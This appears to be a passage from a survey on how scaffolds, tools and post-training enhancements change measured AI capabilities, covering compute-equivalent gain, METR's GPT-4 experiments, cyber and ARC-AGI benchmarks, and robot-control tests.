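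Software around a model can change the format of a test without the tester noticing. Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside several scaffolds. One scaffold split each question into parts, sent each part to a separate copy of the model and combined the replies. It lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 percentage points. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, and only 8 of the 423 partial questions that Gringras inspected contained any trace of them. Gringras then put the options back for 200 questions, which recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The missing options therefore caused a large part of the drop for most of these models, but a tester who saw only the final scores might have concluded that the scaffold made them all less safe.

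### What published results leave out

Readers can check a published test for such problems only if the paper describes how the testers ran the model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined how often papers do this. They used a language model to sort 112,303 search results, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 18,574 papers that tested language models on tasks in medicine, law, programming and other fields. Among the papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of 1,044 abstracts and 21.2% of 524 full texts mentioned whether it was on.

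Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts also generalised from the model tested to "AI" or language models as a class. Someone who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the test used a small, cheap model with its reasoning mode off. Several modest losses can also compound. In their illustration, nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance together preserve 63% of it, if their effects are independent.

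The models tested were often well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points below the later and larger Claude Opus 4.5.

This figure depends heavily on guessed test dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts included a test date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median would have been 3.83 points if they had assumed a full year, and 14.84 if they had assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had a model on the index, the median was 3.52. That figure avoids the guess, but those papers may not be typical of the others, since 28% of medical papers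 gave a date compared with 5% of programming papers.

Using an old model is also a different problem from testing a model poorly, since a newer model's success would not show that the tests had underestimated the older one. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". If outdated models explained many of the reported failures, papers with negative conclusions might be expected to have used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference after allowing for field and year.

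## Measuring what is gained by changes made after training

A better prompt might add 5 percentage points to a mathematics score, while a search engine might add 10 points to a score for factual knowledge. Comparing the points doesn't show which change matters more, because a point may be much harder to gain on one test than on the other. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed comparing such gains by how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement. The fivefold and 20-fold figures that Bengio's group quoted in 2024 appear in this survey.

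### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five kinds: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution selection (choosing which of several answers to submit) and data generation (producing more or better examples for fine-tuning).

Suppose a model trained with computation C scores p on a benchmark, and an enhancement raises its score to p*. If a model without the enhancement would need training computation C′ to score p*, then

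compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The team searched published papers for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of its own. In each case, the gain from the enhancement is at least the ratio of the larger model's training computation to the smaller model's. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a fine-tuned copy, called a verifier, picked the most promising one. This combination beat a version with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the enhancement improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would have.

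The survey includes these estimates, one for each kind of enhancement:

| Kind | Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Examples with step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
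| Scaffolding | An agent that explores and compares sequences of actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Solution selection | A verifier choosing from 100 answers | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data generation | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Over 67 on two hard benchmarks, about 5 on two easier ones | 10% | Unchanged |

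The one-time cost of an enhancement was typically below 1% of the cost of the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so an enhancement at 0.1% of that would cost about $50,000. A 200-fold increase in running costs matters much less to someone who wants one dangerous answer than to a company with millions of users. The estimates leave out labour, which can be the larger expense. For one improved verifier, people judged 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

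These figures are for models such as GPT-3 and PaLM and are now mostly of historical interest. Developers have since made step-by-step reasoning and tool use part of ordinary post-training, so adding them again will probably produce a smaller gain. Consistent with this, Gringras found that prompting five recent models to reason barely changed their accuracy.

### How enhancements use up a safety margin

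The numbers in this example are invented. Ten times more training computation adds 10 points to a model's score, and an enhancement adds 7. Its compute-equivalent gain is

10^(7/10) ≈ 5

If two enhancements each add 7 points when testers try them alone, together they add 14 points only if the second still adds 7 after the first is in place. If both mostly correct the same mistakes, the second might add only 3 points, for a total gain of 10.

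Suppose the developer estimates that the model would need six times as much training computation to become dangerous, and relies on that as its safety margin. On this benchmark, a sixfold increase in training computation corresponds to a gain of 7.8 points. The first enhancement adds 7 points, which reduces the margin from a factor of 6 to a factor of 1.2. The second takes the model past the danger threshold even if it adds only 3 points. Neither change involves training a new model, and an outsider could make both if the weights are public. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise developers to test with the best enhancements available and to leave a buffer for later ones.

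### Where the exchange rate breaks down

The exponent in the example is the number of points the enhancement adds divided by the number that ten times more training adds. If ten times more training added only 1 point, the same 7-point improvement would be a gain of ten million. If more training added nothing, no amount of it would match the enhancement, and the gain would be undefined. A very large gain can therefore mean either that an enhancement is powerful or that further training does little for that task.

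Davidson and colleagues estimated that Minerva, combined with a vote among many sampled answers, gave a gain equivalent to multiplying training computation by 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark and by 6 on another. They considered some of their estimates implausibly high and attributed these to their assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

Flaws in the comparison models also distort the result. The gain of about 9 from step-by-step prompting came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had trained on too little text for its size. Moving up to that model therefore improved scores less than it should have, which made the prompt look more valuable. When the team repeated the calculation with newer models and eight datasets, the gains were only 1.2 to 2 on seven of them, although most of these tasks were also less mathematical. On the eighth,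 a set of algebra problems, the prompt raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the calculation gave 0.05, which would imply severe harm. That figure was meaningless because the larger model had scored below the smaller one.

Gains also depend on what the enhancement was for. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 when people rated how well it followed them, but no gain on many language benchmarks. Published gains are probably larger than usual, because researchers tend to choose tests that suit their methods. For many agent tasks, the gain cannot be calculated because a model without tools cannot do them, however much training it has had.

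A gain measured on a small model may not apply to a large one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of ten sizes over a thousandfold range of computation and then fine-tuned them on the solutions to puzzles. Fine-tuning on the solutions alone raised the success rate on a single attempt at every scale. With 16 attempts, however, the benefit of this fine-tuning shrank as the models got larger. The trend with scale therefore depended on how many attempts the test allowed.

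Researchers know even less about combinations of enhancements. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns, but few papers had measured enhancements both separately and together. The paper on AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, came close by adding six changes one after another. The share of problems solved by a one-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but it fell slightly after three of the six changes.

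### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR measured gains directly by enhancing the same underlying model step by step and recording how many tasks it completed. The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. Some involved programming, repairing servers, building a small web service or solving easy hacking challenges. Others were research questions for an AI assistant, difficult science questions and rough numerical estimates without internet access. METR had not used any of the tasks in its own development work, so it had not tuned its agents to them.

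Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR chose this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so more tokens alone would probably have changed little.

METR first tested a version of GPT-4 that had only been pre-trained, using a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python code. Because such a model only continues text, the prompt included an example of an agent at work. METR then tested OpenAI's March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4 in the same scaffold. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which was probably built on a different pre-trained model, so a higher score could not have been attributed to post-training.

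Keeping the June version constant, METR improved the scaffold. It first switched to OpenAI's built-in format for calling tools, then added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structuring the model's reasoning. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a reward model picked one. METR had made this reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

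| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 after pre-training only, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model with better prompts, more tools and the reward model | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training accounted for most of the improvement, with a gain about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both used METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant, and the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to about twice that.

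METR tentatively concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before judging what it can do, because testing only the pre-trained version of the model in this experiment would have missed most of what the model could achieve. Its second tentative conclusion was that once a developer has done this fine-tuning competently, further dramatic gains may be hard to find, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. The experiment supports the first conclusion much better than the second, which rests on one team's failure to find a large gain with a limited set of techniques.

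Two features of the experiment could have made the gains look too large. METR chose tasks whose difficulty suited its agents, and it included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at least once. Such tasks separate weak agents from strong ones more sharply than a broader selection would. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model, so that model's 5% may be too low.

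Other features of METR's study could have made the gains from enhancements look too small. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which might have more room to improve because OpenAI had perhaps worked on them less. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it did not try some obvious methods, such as training the model on demonstrations by people. It had also developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 before applying them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have exaggerated the gap between the two models and made the gain from enhancements look small by comparison.

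Two popular open-source scaffolds performed noticeably worse than METR's simplest one when used with the same model. A tester who used either one would have unknowingly recorded a lower score.

### Forecasting later gains

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much more capable later enhancements will make the model. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk assessment. They counted only enhancements that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and made each use of the model at most about 100 times more expensive.

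They first converted each published gain into one for an "average task". For example, web browsing gave a model a gain of perhaps 20 on question answering. They judged that browsing helped with about two of their five main types of task, so they multiplied 20 by two-fifths to get 8. To combine two gains, they raised the smaller one to a power between 0 and 1, called its composability, and multiplied the result by the larger one. A composability of 1 means that the gains multiply in full, and 0 means that the smaller one adds nothing. They gave solved examples in the prompt a gain of 26 and step-by-step reasoning a gain of 3 with a composability of 0.5, for a combined gain of 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45. With a composability of 0.6, the two fivefold gains in the invented example would combine to about 13.

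Adding enhancements in order of release date gave a total gain that grew about tenfold a year. This result depended heavily on the composability between different kinds of enhancement, which was assumed rather than measured. Values from 0.3 to 0.8 gave growth of fourfold to fortyfold a year. A hypothetical sixfold safety margin would last about 16 months at the lowest rate, nine months at the central rate and six months at the highest.

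Lifland and colleagues called many of their inputs guesswork and asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. In the one case they could check, they had expected two agent methods, with gains of about 400 and 4 on a question-answering benchmark, to overlap heavily. Together the methods gained about 1,800, slightly more than the product of their separate gains, though this figure comes from an exchange rate fitted to only two models. The trend must eventually slow if the model stays the same. For instance, they thought it practically impossible that enhancements could bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming.

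They eventually recommended that forecasters track performance itself instead of compute-equivalent gain. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) did so, with separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. It predicted a general skill rating from the date and then a benchmark score from that rating. Such forecasts follow the best model available at each date, so they include the effect of new models and do not isolate how much an old model will gain.

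*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which problems a given model would learn to solve. It collected 18 training runs that different groups had carried out on two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, and tested the resulting models on the same problems. Runs that started from the same model tended to produce gains on the same problems. Existing runs predicted these gains better than signals from the original model did, such as how often it already solved a problem or the probability it assigned to a correct solution. This suggests that testers could try versions that others have already fine-tuned, although larger models may behave differently.

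### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, which arrived after the 2023 survey. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating training computation to benchmark scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to estimate how much training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of very hard science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

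A comparison of two Claude models suggested that the training and the longer answers contributed about equally. Because gains multiply, each would account for roughly a factor of 3. Both figures are uncertain because companies rarely disclose which model they started from, so Ho and Berg had to guess the pairs, and because allowing more tokens tended to raise the gain.

Reasoning training helped on a broader range of tasks than many older enhancements did. Reasoning models did better on about 90% of the benchmarks for which Ho and Berg had suitable pairs to compare, usually by more than 5 percentage points. However, most benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning training works best on such tasks.

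A single jump of this kind is not enough to calculate a yearly rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, found too little public data on post-training computation to estimate one. The main existing figure was Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold growth a year, published without explanation. At that rate, the hypothetical sixfold margin would last about 20 months.

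The relationship between training computation and ability may also have changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a pre-trained model predicts text. The loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If better methods caused part of this, a given amount of training computation now produces more ability than it did, and an old compute-equivalent gain no longer represents the same improvement.

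Other researchers have used pre-training loss as the measure instead. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's article in which GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capabilities index. GPT-4.5 scores 137, below o1, although its loss is clearly lower than that of either model.

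In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how quickly open-weight models improve when perplexity, another way of expressing pre-training loss, stays constant. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the perplexity of the pre-trained model behind each. At constant perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the rate at which the best open-weight models improved overall. At 6.9 points a year, scores would rise by the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 14 months.

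This method requires no conversion into training computation, but Ivanov compared different models rather than enhancing one model over time. Applying newer methods to an old set of weights might produce a smaller gain, or a larger one if the original developer had done little post-training. Ivanov was also unsure whether the trend holds for the leading closed models.

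## Abilities that appear with new tools, agent programs and uses

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much an enhancement helps, but not which failures it prevents. Researchers can often find out which failures a scaffold prevents by adding or removing one part of it while keeping the model the same.

### What each part of a scaffold does

Most scaffolds run the model in a loop. The program sends the model a task, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back for the next action, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. In a common version called ReAct, the model also writes a short piece of reasoning before each action. The loop lets the model see the effect of a mistake, such as an error message, and try something else, which it can't do when it has to give its whole answer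 at once.

Running code prevents errors in exact calculations, such as converting a number to binary. An automatic check lets a scaffold make several attempts and keep one that works, even if the model can't identify it.

Keeping a record of earlier actions can improve a model's performance, because the model receives only what the scaffold sends it at each step. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to control a robot to put a block in a box. It succeeded in all four layouts with a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In both failures it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful placing movement. Four layouts are a very small sample, but one would expect such repetition from a model with no record of what it had tried.

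Some scaffolds divide the work among several copies of a model. In METR's Triframe, one copy suggests a strategy before every action, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The program then carries out the highest-rated one, so a single bad proposal is less likely to be carried out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has one main loop that can start extra agents to search the code or make plans.

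### Three results from 2024

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's security research team, published results from testing a scaffold called Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. The same month, Greenblatt published *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that AI researcher François Chollet designed to resist memorisation. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported Palisade Research's results on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

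| Test and model | Score in the simpler setup | Score with the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflow (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.05 out of 1 | 0.71 with one attempt, 1.00 with 20 |
| CyberSecEval 2, advanced memory corruption (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0.16 out of 1 | 0.36 with one attempt, 0.76 with 20 |
| InterCode-CTF (GPT-4o) | 26 of 85 tasks with one attempt, 43 with ten | 79 of 85 tasks with five attempts |
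| ARC-AGI, semi-private tasks (GPT-4o) | 5% | 43% |

Meta's test gave the model a program's source code and required a single answer, without reasoning or running anything. Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Naptime let the model reason, browse the code, run Python, use a debugger and automatically check whether it had succeeded, over up to 16 steps. On the buffer overflow tests, 20 attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20, so extra attempts alone can't explain the gain with Naptime.

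Less of the gain on memory corruption came from the scaffold. Glazunov and Brand had also made the test better at detecting crashes, which by itself raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt from 0.16 to 0.32. They then found that some problems had an easy solution Meta had not intended. After they removed that solution, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in 20 attempts without Naptime and 0.55 with it.

The Naptime scaffold hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests, where the model's score in 20 attempts rose from 0.19 to 0.21. Smaller models had trouble making a long series of tool calls without an error, and the prompt did not mention that the task was to exploit a flaw. When the researchers added a sentence stating the task, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. A tester who tried Naptime only on a weak model with the original prompt might have concluded that it was useless.

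GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score on the buffer overflow tests in CyberSecEval 2, so those tests cannot measure further improvement in stronger models. The index in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks but does not include CyberSecEval 2.

On InterCode-CTF, the original scaffold allowed ten actions and gave the model only its last five results, each cut to 500 characters. Agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Turtayev's team supplied the full history, longer results, more turns, extra software and a fixed format for commands. They also had the model reason before each action and make a plan partway through.

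No single change explains the improvement. The best version, in which a second model, o1-preview, made the plans, solved 81 tasks. It solved 73 without the fixed format, 77 with ten turns instead of thirty, and 78 without planning. A more elaborate method, in which the agent explored several branches and kept the most promising, did no better than the simpler one.

Turtayev and colleagues compare their 95% with an earlier score of 29%, but Google's Gemini 1.0 got that score on a slightly different selection of tasks. GPT-4o's rise from about 30% to over 90% is the fairer comparison, though some of that rise came from extra attempts. Some answers had probably leaked into training data, since an agent told to submit flags without solving the tasks got nine right. A leak would raise the scores in both setups, so it probably explains little of the difference between them. The team declared the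 benchmark saturated in 2024, but Epoch AI's index still includes it, alongside much harder tests.

In ARC-AGI, each task has a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs per task and ran them on the example pairs. Greenblatt then gave GPT-4o the outputs of the 12 most promising programs and had it write about 3,000 revisions. Greenblatt chose the answers by majority vote among the programs that fitted every example. This method solved 50% of 100 sampled public tasks, compared with 37% before the revisions. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without revisions would have taken 100,000 programs per task.

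The method scored 42% on the full public set and 43% on the semi-private one, according to the official leaderboard reproduced in *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). One objection is that the search solved the puzzles, not the model, since programs with no language model had reached 40% on a third set of tasks by trying combinations of operations designed for such puzzles. Greenblatt replies that a few thousand random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o must have worked out something about each rule. This makes the result good evidence that GPT-4o could sometimes find the rule, but not evidence that it could do so reliably.

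OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks. Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has since produced two harder versions of the benchmark.

### How memory changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3

The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and records of reasoning, and attributed the failures to the models' thinking. For example, a model might see what one action did and still misunderstand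 how the game worked.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified another cause of low scores in the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game afresh each time from its past moves and brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the message history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the history when it became too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

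ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison itself, which matters because OpenAI benefits from high scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard scaffold with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the memory features. With reasoning turned off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The memory features also made the runs cheaper, at $17,332 instead of $26,098 for the highest setting.

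ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold because it gives every model the same minimal interface and makes each one choose what to write down. That keeps scores comparable. But if ARC-AGI-3 had measured a dangerous ability, anyone who used the standard score to argue that a model lacked that ability would have been badly wrong.

Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also overstate how much a new model has improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for scaffold) criticises reports that compare GPT-6 Astra's best result, 99.9%, with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, with which Astra scored 62.7%. The newer model was therefore far better under equal conditions, but the change of scaffold made the improvement look even larger. Scaffolds also affect the scores of other companies' models. With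 one from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level.

### When another scaffold adds little

Such gains are larger than usual. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 cases in which the same model took the same benchmark in two different scaffolds. The median difference was about 16 percentage points and the largest was 48. These differences are between a better and a worse scaffold, so they do not mean that a tester who already has a good one can expect another 16 points.

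METR's tests are a useful case because critics had predicted a gain from better agent programs. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. It usually runs models in the agent programs ReAct or Triframe. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical forum post, argued that both were almost certainly worse than Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which had brought much of the recent improvement in practical programming.

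METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between those two agent programs and the alternatives it tested. It compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. To judge the uncertainty, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%.

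METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens to check whether it had run out, but this barely changed the time horizon estimate. A more likely explanation is that the commercial agents are designed to work with a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR tested only two models this way and says its adaptations of the commercial agents were still rough. It also used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version tuned for Codex, though it doubted that the tuned version would have more than doubled the time horizon.

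In 2024, METR found that popular scaffolds can make a model perform worse. It tested GPT-4 with AutoGPT and with a version of ReAct built with LangChain, a widely used programming toolkit. The LangChain agent did very poorly until METR added code to shorten long outputs and stop commands that had run for too long.

A scaffold may help mainly by supplying something the previous setup lacked, which would explain these results. Meta's test had no loop, the original InterCode-CTF agent had too few turns, and the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded the model's reasoning. METR's default agents already had a working loop and large token budgets, so Claude Code and Codex had less to add. Testers are therefore more likely to find a large gap by reading failed runs than by switching to a more complicated scaffold. When METR read the runs in which the commercial agents had done much worse, it found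 that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because of an extra space or line break.

### GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests and in XBOW's agent

In August 2025, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking as its predecessor o3. OpenAI gave the models a computer with standard security tools and ran them 16 times on each of more than 100 puzzles. It also ran them 30 times on each of five simulated networks, and the main GPT-5 reasoning model broke into none of the networks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 series fell short of its threshold for high cyber risk, but added that the puzzle scores were probably lower bounds because a better scaffold could raise them substantially.

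Pattern Labs, an outside company now called Irregular, tested GPT-5 with 50 turns per challenge and used methods intended to draw out its best performance. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. In its own account, Irregular describes runs in which GPT-5 identified the right approach and then failed to follow it.

A week after GPT-5's release, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported much better results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. XBOW sells an automated service that looks for security flaws in its customers' websites and software. Its system has tools designed for language models, agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, a coordinator that assigns the work, and programs that check every finding. When XBOW put GPT-5 into this system, the pass rate on the company's internal benchmark rose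 from 55% to 79%. In the same limited time, the system also broke into nearly twice as many real targets from a platform where companies invite such tests.

The article presents this as proof that XBOW's system brought out abilities that OpenAI's tests had missed, but its figures don't show how much the system added to GPT-5. The 55% came from a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models in the same system, so the comparison shows only that GPT-5 worked better there than those models did. To measure the system's effect, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same targets in a simple scaffold. To challenge OpenAI's comparison with o3, it would also have had to publish o3's score in its own system, but the article says only that XBOW "didn't get much joy out of o3".

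XBOW also has a commercial reason to credit its own system. In a later article on GPT-5.5, XBOW (2026) wrote that the model "supplies the intelligence" while XBOW turns it into a working security service. The results could still be correct, because a model can perform about as well as its predecessor in a simple scaffold and much better in a more capable one, and a coordinator might correct the kinds of failures Irregular saw. The XBOW results are a good reason to run the missing comparison, but they are weak evidence of how it would turn out.

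RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security training can now use agents such as Claude Code to solve all the hard hacking puzzles from its earlier research. In that research, most participants could not solve them, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. This comparison has a similar limitation, since the models also improved over the same period and the agents may account for only part of the improvement.

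### Could earlier models find the flaws credited to Claude Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. If AISLE is right, at least part of the ability existed before Mythos Preview, and nobody had looked for it properly.

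However, a model given only the faulty passage has an easier task than one that must find it among thousands of sound passages in a large program. Glazunov and Brand had warned in 2024 that isolated challenges leave out a large part of security research, which is finding the right places to look.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 functions and one of them is faulty. A model flags the faulty function 90% of the time, but it also flags 5% of the sound ones. It scores 90% when tested on the faulty function alone, but raises about 500 false alarms when run over the whole program.

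Pointing a model to the relevant code is unfair if the person who selects it already knows the answer, because the test then measures whether the model can confirm a flaw. But a scaffold can send every function to the model in turn, which requires no knowledge of the flaw. Small models might do well this way because they are cheap enough to run over everything. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same complete program, scaffold and budget, and count the false alarms. AISLE's claim about recognition is not enough to predict the result.

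Epoch AI reviewed the other public evidence. In records from 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people searching harder could account for much of the rise. On curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests earlier tools had already caught nearly everything it could find there, though curl is only one library.

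Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. Reducing false alarms can still matter a great deal. In the invented example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would leave 10 false alarms to check instead of 500.

The evidence on exploits is clearer. Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures skill at exploiting flaws, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. AISLE's claim doesn't apply to this part of the improvement, because a model can recognise a flaw without exploiting it.

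### Language models that control robots

People can also use a model for tasks far from those its testers had in mind. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks. It could keep only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The new scenes make it harder for a model to succeed by repeating movements that worked during practice. The benchmarking firm calls this first version a research preview.

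How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on the software between them. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested models with several kinds of control. When the models had to direct a robot arm movement by movement, the best completed 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a separate neural network already trained to move the arm. No model could get a humanoid to stand up from the floor, either by setting the forces in its joints directly or by writing a control program.

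When a language model supervises a trained network, much of the combined ability may come from the network. Berman's team found that the network generally did better alone than under a language model's supervision, although the strongest models helped on tasks it could not do alone. Testers therefore need to run the network alone before they credit the language model with a success.

Most language models had never been tested on controlling a robot. Text benchmark scores are a poor guide to this ability, and developers who had never tested it had no failed result to misread. Some older models were tested and did poorly. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 on Berman and colleagues' combined measure across robots and kinds of control, compared with 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The progress since then also appears to come largely from new models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*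 (2026) describes an index of robot-control systems in which relative ability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. It attributes the acceleration to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Language models now hold the top two places in the index, ahead of systems built specifically for robots.

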